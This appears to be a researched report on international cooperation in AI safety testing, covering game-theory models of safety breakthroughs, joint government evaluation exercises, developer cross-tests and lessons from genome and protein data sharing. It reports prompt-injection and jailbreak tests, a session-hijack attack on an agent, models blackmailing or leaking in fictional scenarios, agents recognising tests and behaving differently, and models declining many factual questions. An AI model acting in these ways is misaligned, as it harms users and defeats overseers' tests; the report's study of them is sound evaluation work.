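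Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Overall performance on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on one test of general knowledge, but the ability to recognise harmless records as harmless had almost no correlation with knowledge (0.16). More knowledgeable models behaved worse in fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or leaks of information, with a correlation of −0.44.

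Wang and colleagues also show how easily small samples mislead, since the correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have got a higher headline score on R-Judge than five of the 21 models with valid results.

*AcademiClaw* (2026) found that safety scores and task scores were only weakly correlated within each of six models. The gap between developers was more striking. Two Claude models scored 83 to 85 out of 100 for staying inside their assigned workspace, while Gemini scored about 32. These results suggest that much of a model's safe behaviour depends on its developer's choices, and that rival countries might be able to share some methods for improving it without handing over much general capability.

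### Can a safety breakthrough increase risk?

Sharing a safety method could backfire even if it reveals nothing about capabilities. Drivers who feel protected by a seat belt may drive a little faster, an effect called risk compensation, though this cancels only part of the seat belt's benefit. But AI developers are also competing, so one that gains a better safety method may take more risks to get ahead.

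Robert Trager and four colleagues built a model of this problem in 2022. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that turned it into an interactive web tool, explains that developers in the model trade safety against performance. A breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, so developers pursue higher performance, and competition can eliminate the whole safety benefit.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $10 billion. Each can build a cautious system, with a 5% chance of disaster, or a bold one, with a 40% chance. A bold system always beats a cautious one, and if both developers make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Only the winner's system goes into use. A disaster destroys the market and costs each developer $10 billion. If both are cautious, each can expect, in billions of dollars:

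½ × 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.25

A developer that switches to the bold system while the other stays cautious is sure to win the competition, but can expect only:

0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 10 = 2

Neither has a reason to switch, so both can stay cautious. If researchers then publish a method that halves the bold system's risk to 20%, switching alone is worth 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 10 = 6, which is more than 4.25, so both developers switch. The chance of disaster rises from 5% to 20%, and each developer's expected payoff falls from 4.25 to 2.

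| Risk of the bold system | Gain from switching alone ($ billion) | Gain if both stay cautious ($ billion) | Developers' choice | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 4.25 | Cautious | 5% |
| 20% | 6 | 4.25 | Bold | 20% |
| 4% | 9.2 | 4.25 | Bold | 4% |

In the last row, the result fails because the method is good enough to make even bold developers safer than cautious ones used to be. The result also fails if the developers were already bold. Each would choose the bold system even at 40% risk if it expected the other to do so, because a cautious developer would lose the market and still face the same disaster. Halving the bold system's risk then halves the chance of disaster. Modeling Cooperation makes the same point about companies that have already pushed performance as far as they practically can. A rule against bold systems would also prevent the switch from cautious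 to bold.

The example is exaggerated because it allows only two choices. In Trager's model, developers can adjust their risk in small steps. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a breakthrough would make the world less safe. The more realistic worry is that it would make the world only slightly safer.

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a safety improvement can raise the risk of disaster when states choose between distinct versions of a technology. In one of their examples, two mildly hostile states always use the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Just above 17%, the state that is behind can hold back, so an improvement that lowers the risk from just above 17% to just below it makes an eventual disaster more likely. Greater hostility makes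 disaster more likely overall, but it also makes safety research more likely to help, because bitter enemies may already be using their riskiest systems. In this model, it can therefore make more sense to share a modest safety improvement with an enemy than with a mild competitor.

A newer model gives more reason for hope about the pace of safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. Faster safety progress makes it easier for both firms to hold back, a policy the paper calls pacing, because a firm that pauses waits less time for safety to catch up. But racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances, and it is the only equilibrium if the danger from getting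 ahead is low enough.

The last finding resembles risk compensation, so the models don't really contradict each other. A method that makes reckless development less dangerous can encourage recklessness, while safety research that keeps up with capabilities gives developers less reason to advance faster than it does. The models don't measure how large either effect is among real companies. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest systems, because one firm can build a lead before the other can respond. This strengthens the case for sharing verification methods in particular.

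### Publishing the method but not the questions

In selective disclosure, researchers publish how an evaluation works, how to score it and perhaps the overall results, but withhold the test items that could help someone cause harm. For example, testing whether a model can help make a pathogen more dangerous may require an expert to write questions and correct answers that amount to a partial recipe. Other countries can learn how to design such a test without seeing those questions and answers.

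WMDP, the biology test in the table of benchmarks above, was published in 2024 with 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Sensitive material was removed before publication, and the questions cover knowledge related to weapons instead of the most dangerous knowledge itself. This makes them safer to share but a less direct measure of the danger.

Withholding questions also keeps them out of training data, where a model could memorise the answers and get a misleadingly high score. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and a rival government may not believe a result it can't reproduce. To address this, each country could write its own questions using the shared method. Or they could run the test inside a sealed computer system that receives one side's model and the other side's questions and releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations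 of systems that keep test data private in this way.

In economic terms, the published method is a public good and the withheld questions are a club good, shared only with trusted partners. It is not always obvious what to withhold, because methods can be sensitive too. A technique that draws out a model's best performance might need to be withheld even if it contains no facts about weapons.

Even a warning about a hazard can have mixed effects. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a firm that can warn a competitor, which may respond by taking precautions or by speeding up its own research. In the model, voluntary, unpaid warnings reduce the overall chance of an accident. Paying firms to give more warnings can help up to a point, after which the harm from faster research outweighs the benefit of extra precautions. This suggests governments should make hazards easy to report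 but be careful about rewarding reports too generously.

### What the law allows

Export controls can restrict knowledge as well as goods. Before working with colleagues in a rival country, American researchers may have to check the Commerce Control List, which covers items such as encryption software, and make sure their partners are not under sanctions. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export, even within the United States. Companies planning joint ventures may also face government reviews of foreign investment.

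US export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can freely obtain. A researcher may therefore be allowed to publish a safety method but need a licence to discuss an unpublished version with a Chinese colleague. The exemption suits protocols and published test methods. It is less useful for verification tools that depend on a chip's secret details, and it does not cover the chips in a shared computing cluster. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, with the stated aim of protecting its lead, so a joint cluster in China would conflict with that policy.

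China has its own list of technologies that companies need permission to export. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including software that uses data about people's behaviour to recommend content to them.

Legal uncertainty can obstruct even the safest kind of cooperation. In May 2019, the United States put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on a trade blacklist. IEEE, an engineering association that sets many technical standards, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban a few days later after the US government clarified the rules. American companies still did not know how much they could say in standards meetings that Huawei attended. Some held back, which left Huawei with more influence over the standards. In June 2020, the Commerce Department issued a rule that let American companies take part. A similar exemption for AI safety protocols, written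 before the first meeting, would avoid similar confusion.

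## What has joint research on frontier AI safety produced?

Since 2024, members of an international network of government institutes have tested AI models together three times and written a common guide to testing. This work has mostly taught governments how to test models reliably. New findings about the most capable models have come mainly from smaller groups, such as two governments working with one developer or two developers testing each other's models.

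### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

In November 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI. A year later, they launched an international network in San Francisco with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member of the network.

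According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement*, the members planned to advance research, share the most relevant results "as appropriate", and work towards common ways of testing advanced AI. The words "as appropriate" left each member free to decide what to share.

In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Two leading members had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one, part of the US standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation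 (CAISI) that June. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists its aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

The new name suggests a narrower purpose. Governments can all use accurate measurements, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. The United States has stayed in the network while rejecting global control of AI. But members who meet only to discuss measurement have less reason to agree on what to do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

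### One model, three scores

In the first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the teams got different scores for the same model on the same tests.

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
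| School mathematics (% correct) | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The teams then compared code and transcripts, and traced the gap in their scores to differences in how long an answer could be and how the software extracted the final number. A program can mark a correct solution wrong if it cuts the model off early or takes the number from the wrong place. Fixing such problems raised Singapore's score by more than six points.

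The reading test includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of words in the model's answer that belong there, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model included:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "Marie Curie of Poland", recall is 1 but precision is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. Instructions to answer briefly can therefore raise the score without improving the model's understanding. The American team spent longer refining its instructions and, unlike the other two, had the model reason step by step. If the three governments had agreed to regulate any model scoring above 80, only the United States would have regulated this one.

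The network chose the mathematics and reading tests to learn about working together, and acknowledged that leading models had probably already mastered them. The exercise revealed almost nothing new about Llama, but its lesson matters for any agreement that depends on test scores, because governments that agree on a limit must also agree on how to measure it.

### Do safeguards work outside English?

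The American team also tested Llama in fourteen languages and found that it did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The second exercise, led by Singapore, examined whether models' safeguards also weaken in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

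The institutes started with 699 English prompts and produced more than 6,000 new translations, which native speakers checked. Some prompts asked for help with a crime, and others were harmless. People then judged whether each answer from two models was acceptable, meaning relevant and safe. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. It is unclear from the results which model got which score.

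Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The gap also appeared in languages with plenty of training text, such as Japanese and Mandarin, and it varied with the type of harm.

| Type of harm | English prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking (tricks for getting around a model's rules) | 251 | Weakest safeguards, especially outside English; only about 50% of answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model |
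| Privacy | 148 | English was worse than the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other |
| Intellectual property | 100 | Strongest safeguards in most languages |
| Violent and non-violent crime | 200 | Between these extremes in most languages |

The institutes also tested whether a third AI model could do the judging, since people can't read millions of answers. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most commonly, they disagreed when the model being tested gave a warning and then provided the harmful information. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human judge rejected it because the details would help someone do the test.

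The same disagreement rate can leave the final score accurate or far off, depending on which way the mistakes go. Suppose people accept 70 of 100 answers. If an AI judge wrongly rejects ten of those and wrongly accepts ten others, its score is also 70%, despite 20 mistakes. If all 20 mistakes are wrong acceptances, its score is 90%. Mistakes that come mostly from missing harmful details after a warning are wrong acceptances, so they make a model look safer than it is.

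Local knowledge also exposed flaws in the questions. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal.

Vij and colleagues call the results indicative, since most languages had few human judges and the scores come from a single run. Neither model was among the world's most capable. Still, a test programme in ten languages is a summation good, to which each country can add native speakers that the others lack. Singapore's institute also put the test data into Moonshot, its free testing software, so any developer can use them.

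### Testing agents

The third exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks.

For the first part, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay dropped out. The tools were simulated, so an agent that sent money to a criminal did no real harm. The tasks fell into three groups:

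- In malicious tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused.
- In injection tasks, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for instance to send private data to a stranger. The agent had to do the harmless task and ignore the instruction.
- In ambiguous tasks, a harmless request could go wrong. An agent told to post a list of tweets might find a password in one of them, and had to leave it out or ask the user.

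The larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35%, averaging 23%. These rates are far below those in the multilingual exercise, although the models and tasks differed. English had a slight advantage overall, but only with the larger model.

An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, by refusing a harmless task, or by using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in a technical failure. The low pass rates therefore reflect both dangerous behavior and incompetence, which call for different remedies. A more capable agent might make fewer mistakes on harmless tasks but also carry out harmful ones more successfully. France's institute proposed separately measuring how often an agent both accepts a harmful task and completes it.

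Small differences between languages mean little. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is:

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.04

Chance alone could therefore move the result by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The gap between the two models is much larger than that, but many of the gaps between languages are not.

AI judges did worse here than in the multilingual exercise. One judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. When they disagreed with people, both were usually too lenient. In one task a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless.

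Some agents also appeared to notice that they were in a test. One generated a false identity for a US Social Security application and described this as a simulation. The testers found at least seven such cases in English alone. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score is a poor guide to what it will do in real use. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, which would also reduce technical errors.

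The cyber part used 119 puzzles in which an agent must break into a deliberately weak computer system or solve a similar problem to find a hidden piece of text. British, European and Australian teams ran two open models on each puzzle ten times, then changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), helped it solve almost no additional puzzles. Between 13% and 40% of the failed tasks involved faults in the test computers, so some failures were the testers' fault.

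Repeated attempts mattered more. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 of them in some attempts but not in others. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

An average success rate of 30% would greatly understate the threat from a criminal who can try ten times and needs to succeed only once. Seah and colleagues suggest that later exercises should report the chance of at least one success.

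Even published results can contain mistakes. Seah and colleagues find that Model E did worse when testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, while Model F was unaffected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reverses the two models. The detailed analysis supports Seah and colleagues' version, but outsiders can't rerun the test to check because the models are anonymous.

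The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not named as a participant in the second or third, although the cyber part used American code for some of its puzzles. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026 and mentions no fourth exercise. The network's members had turned to writing guidance by then.

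### A guide to the easier tests

In February 2026 the network's members, including the United States, published a list of practices they agreed on. The practices in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* include stating a test's purpose in advance, reporting uncertainty, describing methods so that others can repeat them, and considering different languages and cultures. Members had not settled which details evaluators should keep secret or how to test whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them.

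In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a fuller guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for independent evaluators, such as a company that tests models for a bank or a ministry. The guide recommends that evaluators score all models' answers in the same way, though they may need to give each model different instructions to bring out its best performance. It also recommends checking an automatic judge's ratings against people's ratings on a representative sample. Both recommendations address problems that arose in the joint exercises.

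The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model would help someone cause harm. It also leaves out agents, writing new tests and interpreting results. These are some of the most important and difficult parts of judging whether a frontier model is dangerous. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

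Individual institutes have addressed some of the open questions. Canada's institute recommends being as open as possible, with selective disclosure for biological and cyber tests. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision a test could change.

### Agreeing on the evidence

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, brings together what scientists already know about AI safety. More than 100 experts contributed, led by Yoshua Bengio, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union. Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the report.

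The report assesses evidence about AI's capabilities, risks and safeguards without recommending particular policies. It warned that testing before release had become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a problem that also arose on a small scale in the agent exercise. Government officials can use such an assessment instead of judging several hundred studies themselves.

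The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers what researchers should do next. It came out of a meeting in May that drew contributors from 13 countries, among them people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes took part, as did scientists from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting priorities, which include:

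- tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems
- methods for making open-weight models safer, since nobody can recall the weights after release
- ways for society to withstand misuse that developers fail to prevent, such as faster repair of software flaws

The last priority reflects a change since the first consensus in 2025, which concentrated on assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version adds resilience as a fourth area because misuse and accidents have grown. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

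This detailed agreement between American and Chinese experts is valuable because it shows funders which problems both sides want solved. But it only lists research priorities, and doesn't commit any company or government to fund them. Bengio and colleagues also observe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and call for stronger incentives to use those methods.

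### Who has tested the most capable models?

A country can test a downloadable model without anyone's permission, but many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers. Testing those models thoroughly usually requires the developer's help, which developers have given to a few partners rather than the whole network.

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. o1 solved 45% of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Cybench was the harder of the two sets later used in the agent exercise. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way to take control of ChatGPT Agent's session and impersonate its user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

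In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks, while OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered many more but made more mistakes.

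Each company had developed its tests while working on its own models, so the comparisons may not be entirely fair. But a rival has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, and Anthropic's praise of o3 went against its interest. Unlike the network's anonymous results, the exercise's results also named the models tested, which millions of people were using.

| Joint work | Participants | Main product |
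|---|---|---|
| First exercise, 2024 | Three institutes, with advice from the rest | Method: why scores differ |
| Multilingual exercise, 2025 | Institutes from nine network members | Method and translated prompts, with findings about two open models |
| Agent exercise, 2025 | Institutes from nine network members | Method, with limited findings about anonymous models |
| Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Two governments and the developers | Findings about leading models |
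| Cross-tests, 2025 | Two companies | Findings about leading models |

This pattern follows from what each kind of work requires. A method becomes more useful as more institutes adopt it, and sharing it reveals little. Producing a finding about an unreleased model may require access to the company's secrets, and each additional partner could leak them. Findings also go out of date faster than methods. The models tested in 2024 and 2025 are no longer the most capable, but institutes still need to check their AI judges and set sensible limits on the length of answers.

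The network's work on methods has been worthwhile, although it is hard to say how much of it would have happened anyway, because researchers outside government also know that prompts affect scores and that AI judges make mistakes. The clearest contribution from cooperation between governments is the multilingual material, which no single institute had the staff to produce. The weakest point is that no published joint exercise has had all ten members apply the shared methods to a named frontier model.

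### When does cooperation become collusion?

In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He compared this to aviation, where competing firms have long cooperated on safety, and said that the collaboration mattered more than first obtaining an antitrust exemption. Kitson gives no details of joint experiments or results.

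Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to raise prices or restrict what they sell. Companies that share a test for dangerous behaviour can still compete as before. An agreement to delay new models is legally much riskier, because customers would have to wait for a better product even if the delay made it safer. An agreement not to release any model that fails a certain test carries more legal risk than sharing the test but less than agreeing to a delay.

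Two days after Kitson's article, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Such a suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, since company lawyers may advise researchers to avoid meetings that a court could later examine.

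Kitson describes a proposal by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff for a limited antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would help with some of the gravest dangers, but it would not clearly protect companies that compare evidence of a model deceiving its testers, unless the deception also involved one of those threats. An exemption for publishing safety tests and their results would cover more research without allowing companies to agree on release dates.

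In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If signatories do share alerts, these could be more useful to researchers than the promised testing, because developers rarely know fully how their rivals' systems fail.

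### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The American and Chinese governments held no official AI dialogue for two years after their meeting in Geneva in May 2024. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to start a new one, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would seek "best practices" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported.

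The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another session in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which commit the governments to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The quoted passages don't mention joint research, shared tests or funding. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

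*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published in Caixin on 24 November, still described the next session as scheduled for that month. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would go well beyond exchanging views, and each government would need a way to check the other's developers.

The incident channel is an easier starting point for research. Officials will need to know which events to report through it, and Bucknall and colleagues think a common definition of an "AI incident" is among the safest things rivals can share. Scientists in the two countries could then use that definition to start comparing what went wrong without first showing each other their models.

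## What do genome, protein, nuclear and physics collaborations teach?

Governments have tested AI models together only since 2024, too short a time to show which arrangements last. Scientists have shared gene sequences, protein structures, reactor experiments and particle accelerators for decades, under rules that range from release within a day to secrecy for nine years.

### The 24-hour rule

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China divided the work. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing, as Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan report in *The Bermuda Triangle* (2018).

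In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would put new sequences online within about 24 hours, free for anyone to use. Scientists normally shared data when they published a paper, and the project's American funders had until then allowed six months for release. HUGO's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* (1996) records that everyone present endorsed the principles, though legal constraints might make them hard for some centres to follow.

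The idea of daily release came from biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had also taken up human sequencing. Frequent sharing had helped the worm laboratories catch mistakes and coordinate their work. In the human project, it was also meant to guard against gene patents, which many scientists feared would obstruct research. Others objected that hasty release would spread errors and break the conventions of scientific publishing.

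The rule also clashed with policies on publicly funded research in Germany, France and Japan, which had to make exceptions to stay in the project. They had little choice, because two funders held most of the money. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, adds that American laboratories that withheld sequences could expect this to count against them in later grant reviews.

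In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the whole human genome within three years. The public project, which had been aiming for 2005, moved its target up to 2003 and promised a draft before then. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped work on the genome, and by 2003 the public project had itself sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

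Until then, Celera controlled the genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academic scientists could use it free for non-commercial research. But nobody could pass it on, and companies needed a licence to sell products based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for Celera's data, although they knew the public project would soon release the same genes for free.

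### What two years of restrictions cost

Celera's terms covered some genes for a year or two and never covered others, so Williams could measure how the terms affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 appeared first in Celera's data. For each gene, Williams counted the papers that linked it to a disease or other trait and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it.

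| What Williams compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Celera's genes with other genes sequenced in 2001 | By 2009, 1.2 papers per gene against 2.1, and 3.0% used in a diagnostic test against 5.4% |
| The same gene before and after Celera's terms ended | 0.11 fewer papers a year under the terms, equal to about 45% of the average |
| 1,047 Celera genes freed in 2002 with 635 freed in 2003 | Knowledge about the genes freed later stayed roughly a year behind |

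Comparing Celera's genes with other genes is the least reliable method. The public project had first sequenced genes already known to matter, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were probably less promising. Following the same gene over time avoids this problem. So does comparing Celera's genes with one another, because earlier research on a gene did not predict whether the public project would sequence it in 2002 or 2003.

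Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, a large effect for terms that expired within two years and gave academics free access. The obstacle was probably bargaining. A company with an idea for a diagnostic test had to agree on a price with Celera, which did not know what the test would cost to develop, and explaining the idea to Celera could give the idea away.

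The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If competition from Celera brought the public sequence forward by even one year, nearly 28,000 genes became available sooner, while Celera's restrictions held back work on about 1,700. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have worked better than the restrictions. For example, a public body could have paid Celera to release its gene sequences. A government could make a similar offer to an AI company for a good safety test.

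AI safety researchers could copy part of the Bermuda rule. Teams that test the same model would find errors sooner if they exchanged results daily, since teams in the first joint testing exercise explained their conflicting scores by comparing code and transcripts. But if researchers published a new way to get past a model's safeguards within a day of finding it, attackers would have it before the developer could respond. Public funders also could not enforce the rule as they did in genomics, because AI companies pay for much of their own safety research and can ignore conditions attached to public grants.

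Even in genetics, the rule suits only some data. The project produced a reference sequence from a small number of anonymous donors, but most genomes sequenced today belong to identifiable patients. China now restricts what genetic data can leave the country, although the Chinese genomics company BGI Group (2026) sent a delegation to Bermuda in February 2026 to celebrate the rule's thirtieth anniversary.

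### How journals built an archive

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape, scientists often grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work backwards from the pattern the rays make. The Protein Data Bank has collected protein structures since 1971 and now holds more than 230,000, which anyone may download and use for any purpose.

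At first, depositing a structure was voluntary. By the 1980s it was clear that much valuable data would be lost, and the biologist Fred Richards helped organise a petition to make deposit a condition of publication. Berman and Burley report in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* that an international committee issued guidelines in 1989, and that most journals eventually began to refuse papers whose structures were not in the archive. Many funders made deposit a condition of their grants. Since 2008 scientists have also had to deposit their X-ray measurements, so the archive's staff can check each structure against the evidence for it.

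Journals solved the free-rider problem with little effort. A scientist can easily keep a structure secret, but then cannot publish a paper about it. The journals used an excludable good, space in their pages, to obtain data that they wanted everyone to have.

Public agencies and charities in the United States, Europe and Asia pay for the archive, and each region's centre processes deposits from its own scientists. Berman and Burley, who have both helped run the American centre, give its costs for 2023.

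| Task | Cost in 2023 | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and adding 6,698 new structures | $2.8 million | $420 per structure |
| Preserving 214,070 structures | $2.2 million | $10 per structure |
| Giving access to 8.2 million internet addresses | $2.5 million | 30 cents per address |

Repeating all the experiments behind the Protein Data Bank would cost about $21 billion, or nearly $100,000 per structure. That figure overstates the archive's worth if nobody would repeat many of them. But RCSB PDB, the archive's American centre, spends only about 0.01% of the replacement cost each year to preserve the whole collection, so even a small fraction of the benefits would justify the expense. RCSB PDB describes its data as a "global Public Good", and they fit the economic definition well.

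### From the archive to AlphaFold

For decades, researchers tried to predict a protein's shape from the order of the molecules in its chain. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, largely succeeded in 2020 for single proteins. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank and on public collections of protein sequences from many species. When two positions in a protein tend to change together as species evolve, they are probably close in the folded shape. AlphaFold learned from the known structures how to use such patterns to predict where the protein's atoms are.

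AlphaFold proved itself in CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories have already found these shapes but not yet made them public, so entrants cannot look up the answers. The contest therefore depended on temporary secrecy as well as on fifty years of openly shared data. AlphaFold won easily, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. By 2022, DeepMind and a European institute had posted more than 200 million predicted structures online, hundreds of times the number that experiments had produced.

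The archive was founded in 1971, when nobody was collecting training data for AI, and structural biologists now probably make up less than 1% of its users. If only contributors had been allowed to use the data, DeepMind, the company that made the most of it, might have been shut out. Using open data did not oblige DeepMind to be equally open. It published AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without the code. After scientists protested, it released the code months later, with limits on commercial use of the model.

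A similar archive for AI safety could hold test transcripts and incident reports, and conferences could reject papers whose authors had not deposited theirs. This rule would work for academics but not for AI companies, which can announce results on their own websites. Drug companies likewise hold many protein structures they never intend to publish. A regulator would have to require companies to deposit their data, perhaps as a condition of selling a model.

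AI safety records would also be harder to check than protein structures. Curators can compare a structure with X-ray measurements, but the judges in the joint AI exercises often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful. The records would go out of date too. A transcript from 2024 contains the answers of a model that few people still use, whereas haemoglobin still has the shape that scientists worked out around 1960.

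### Reactor experiments for paying members

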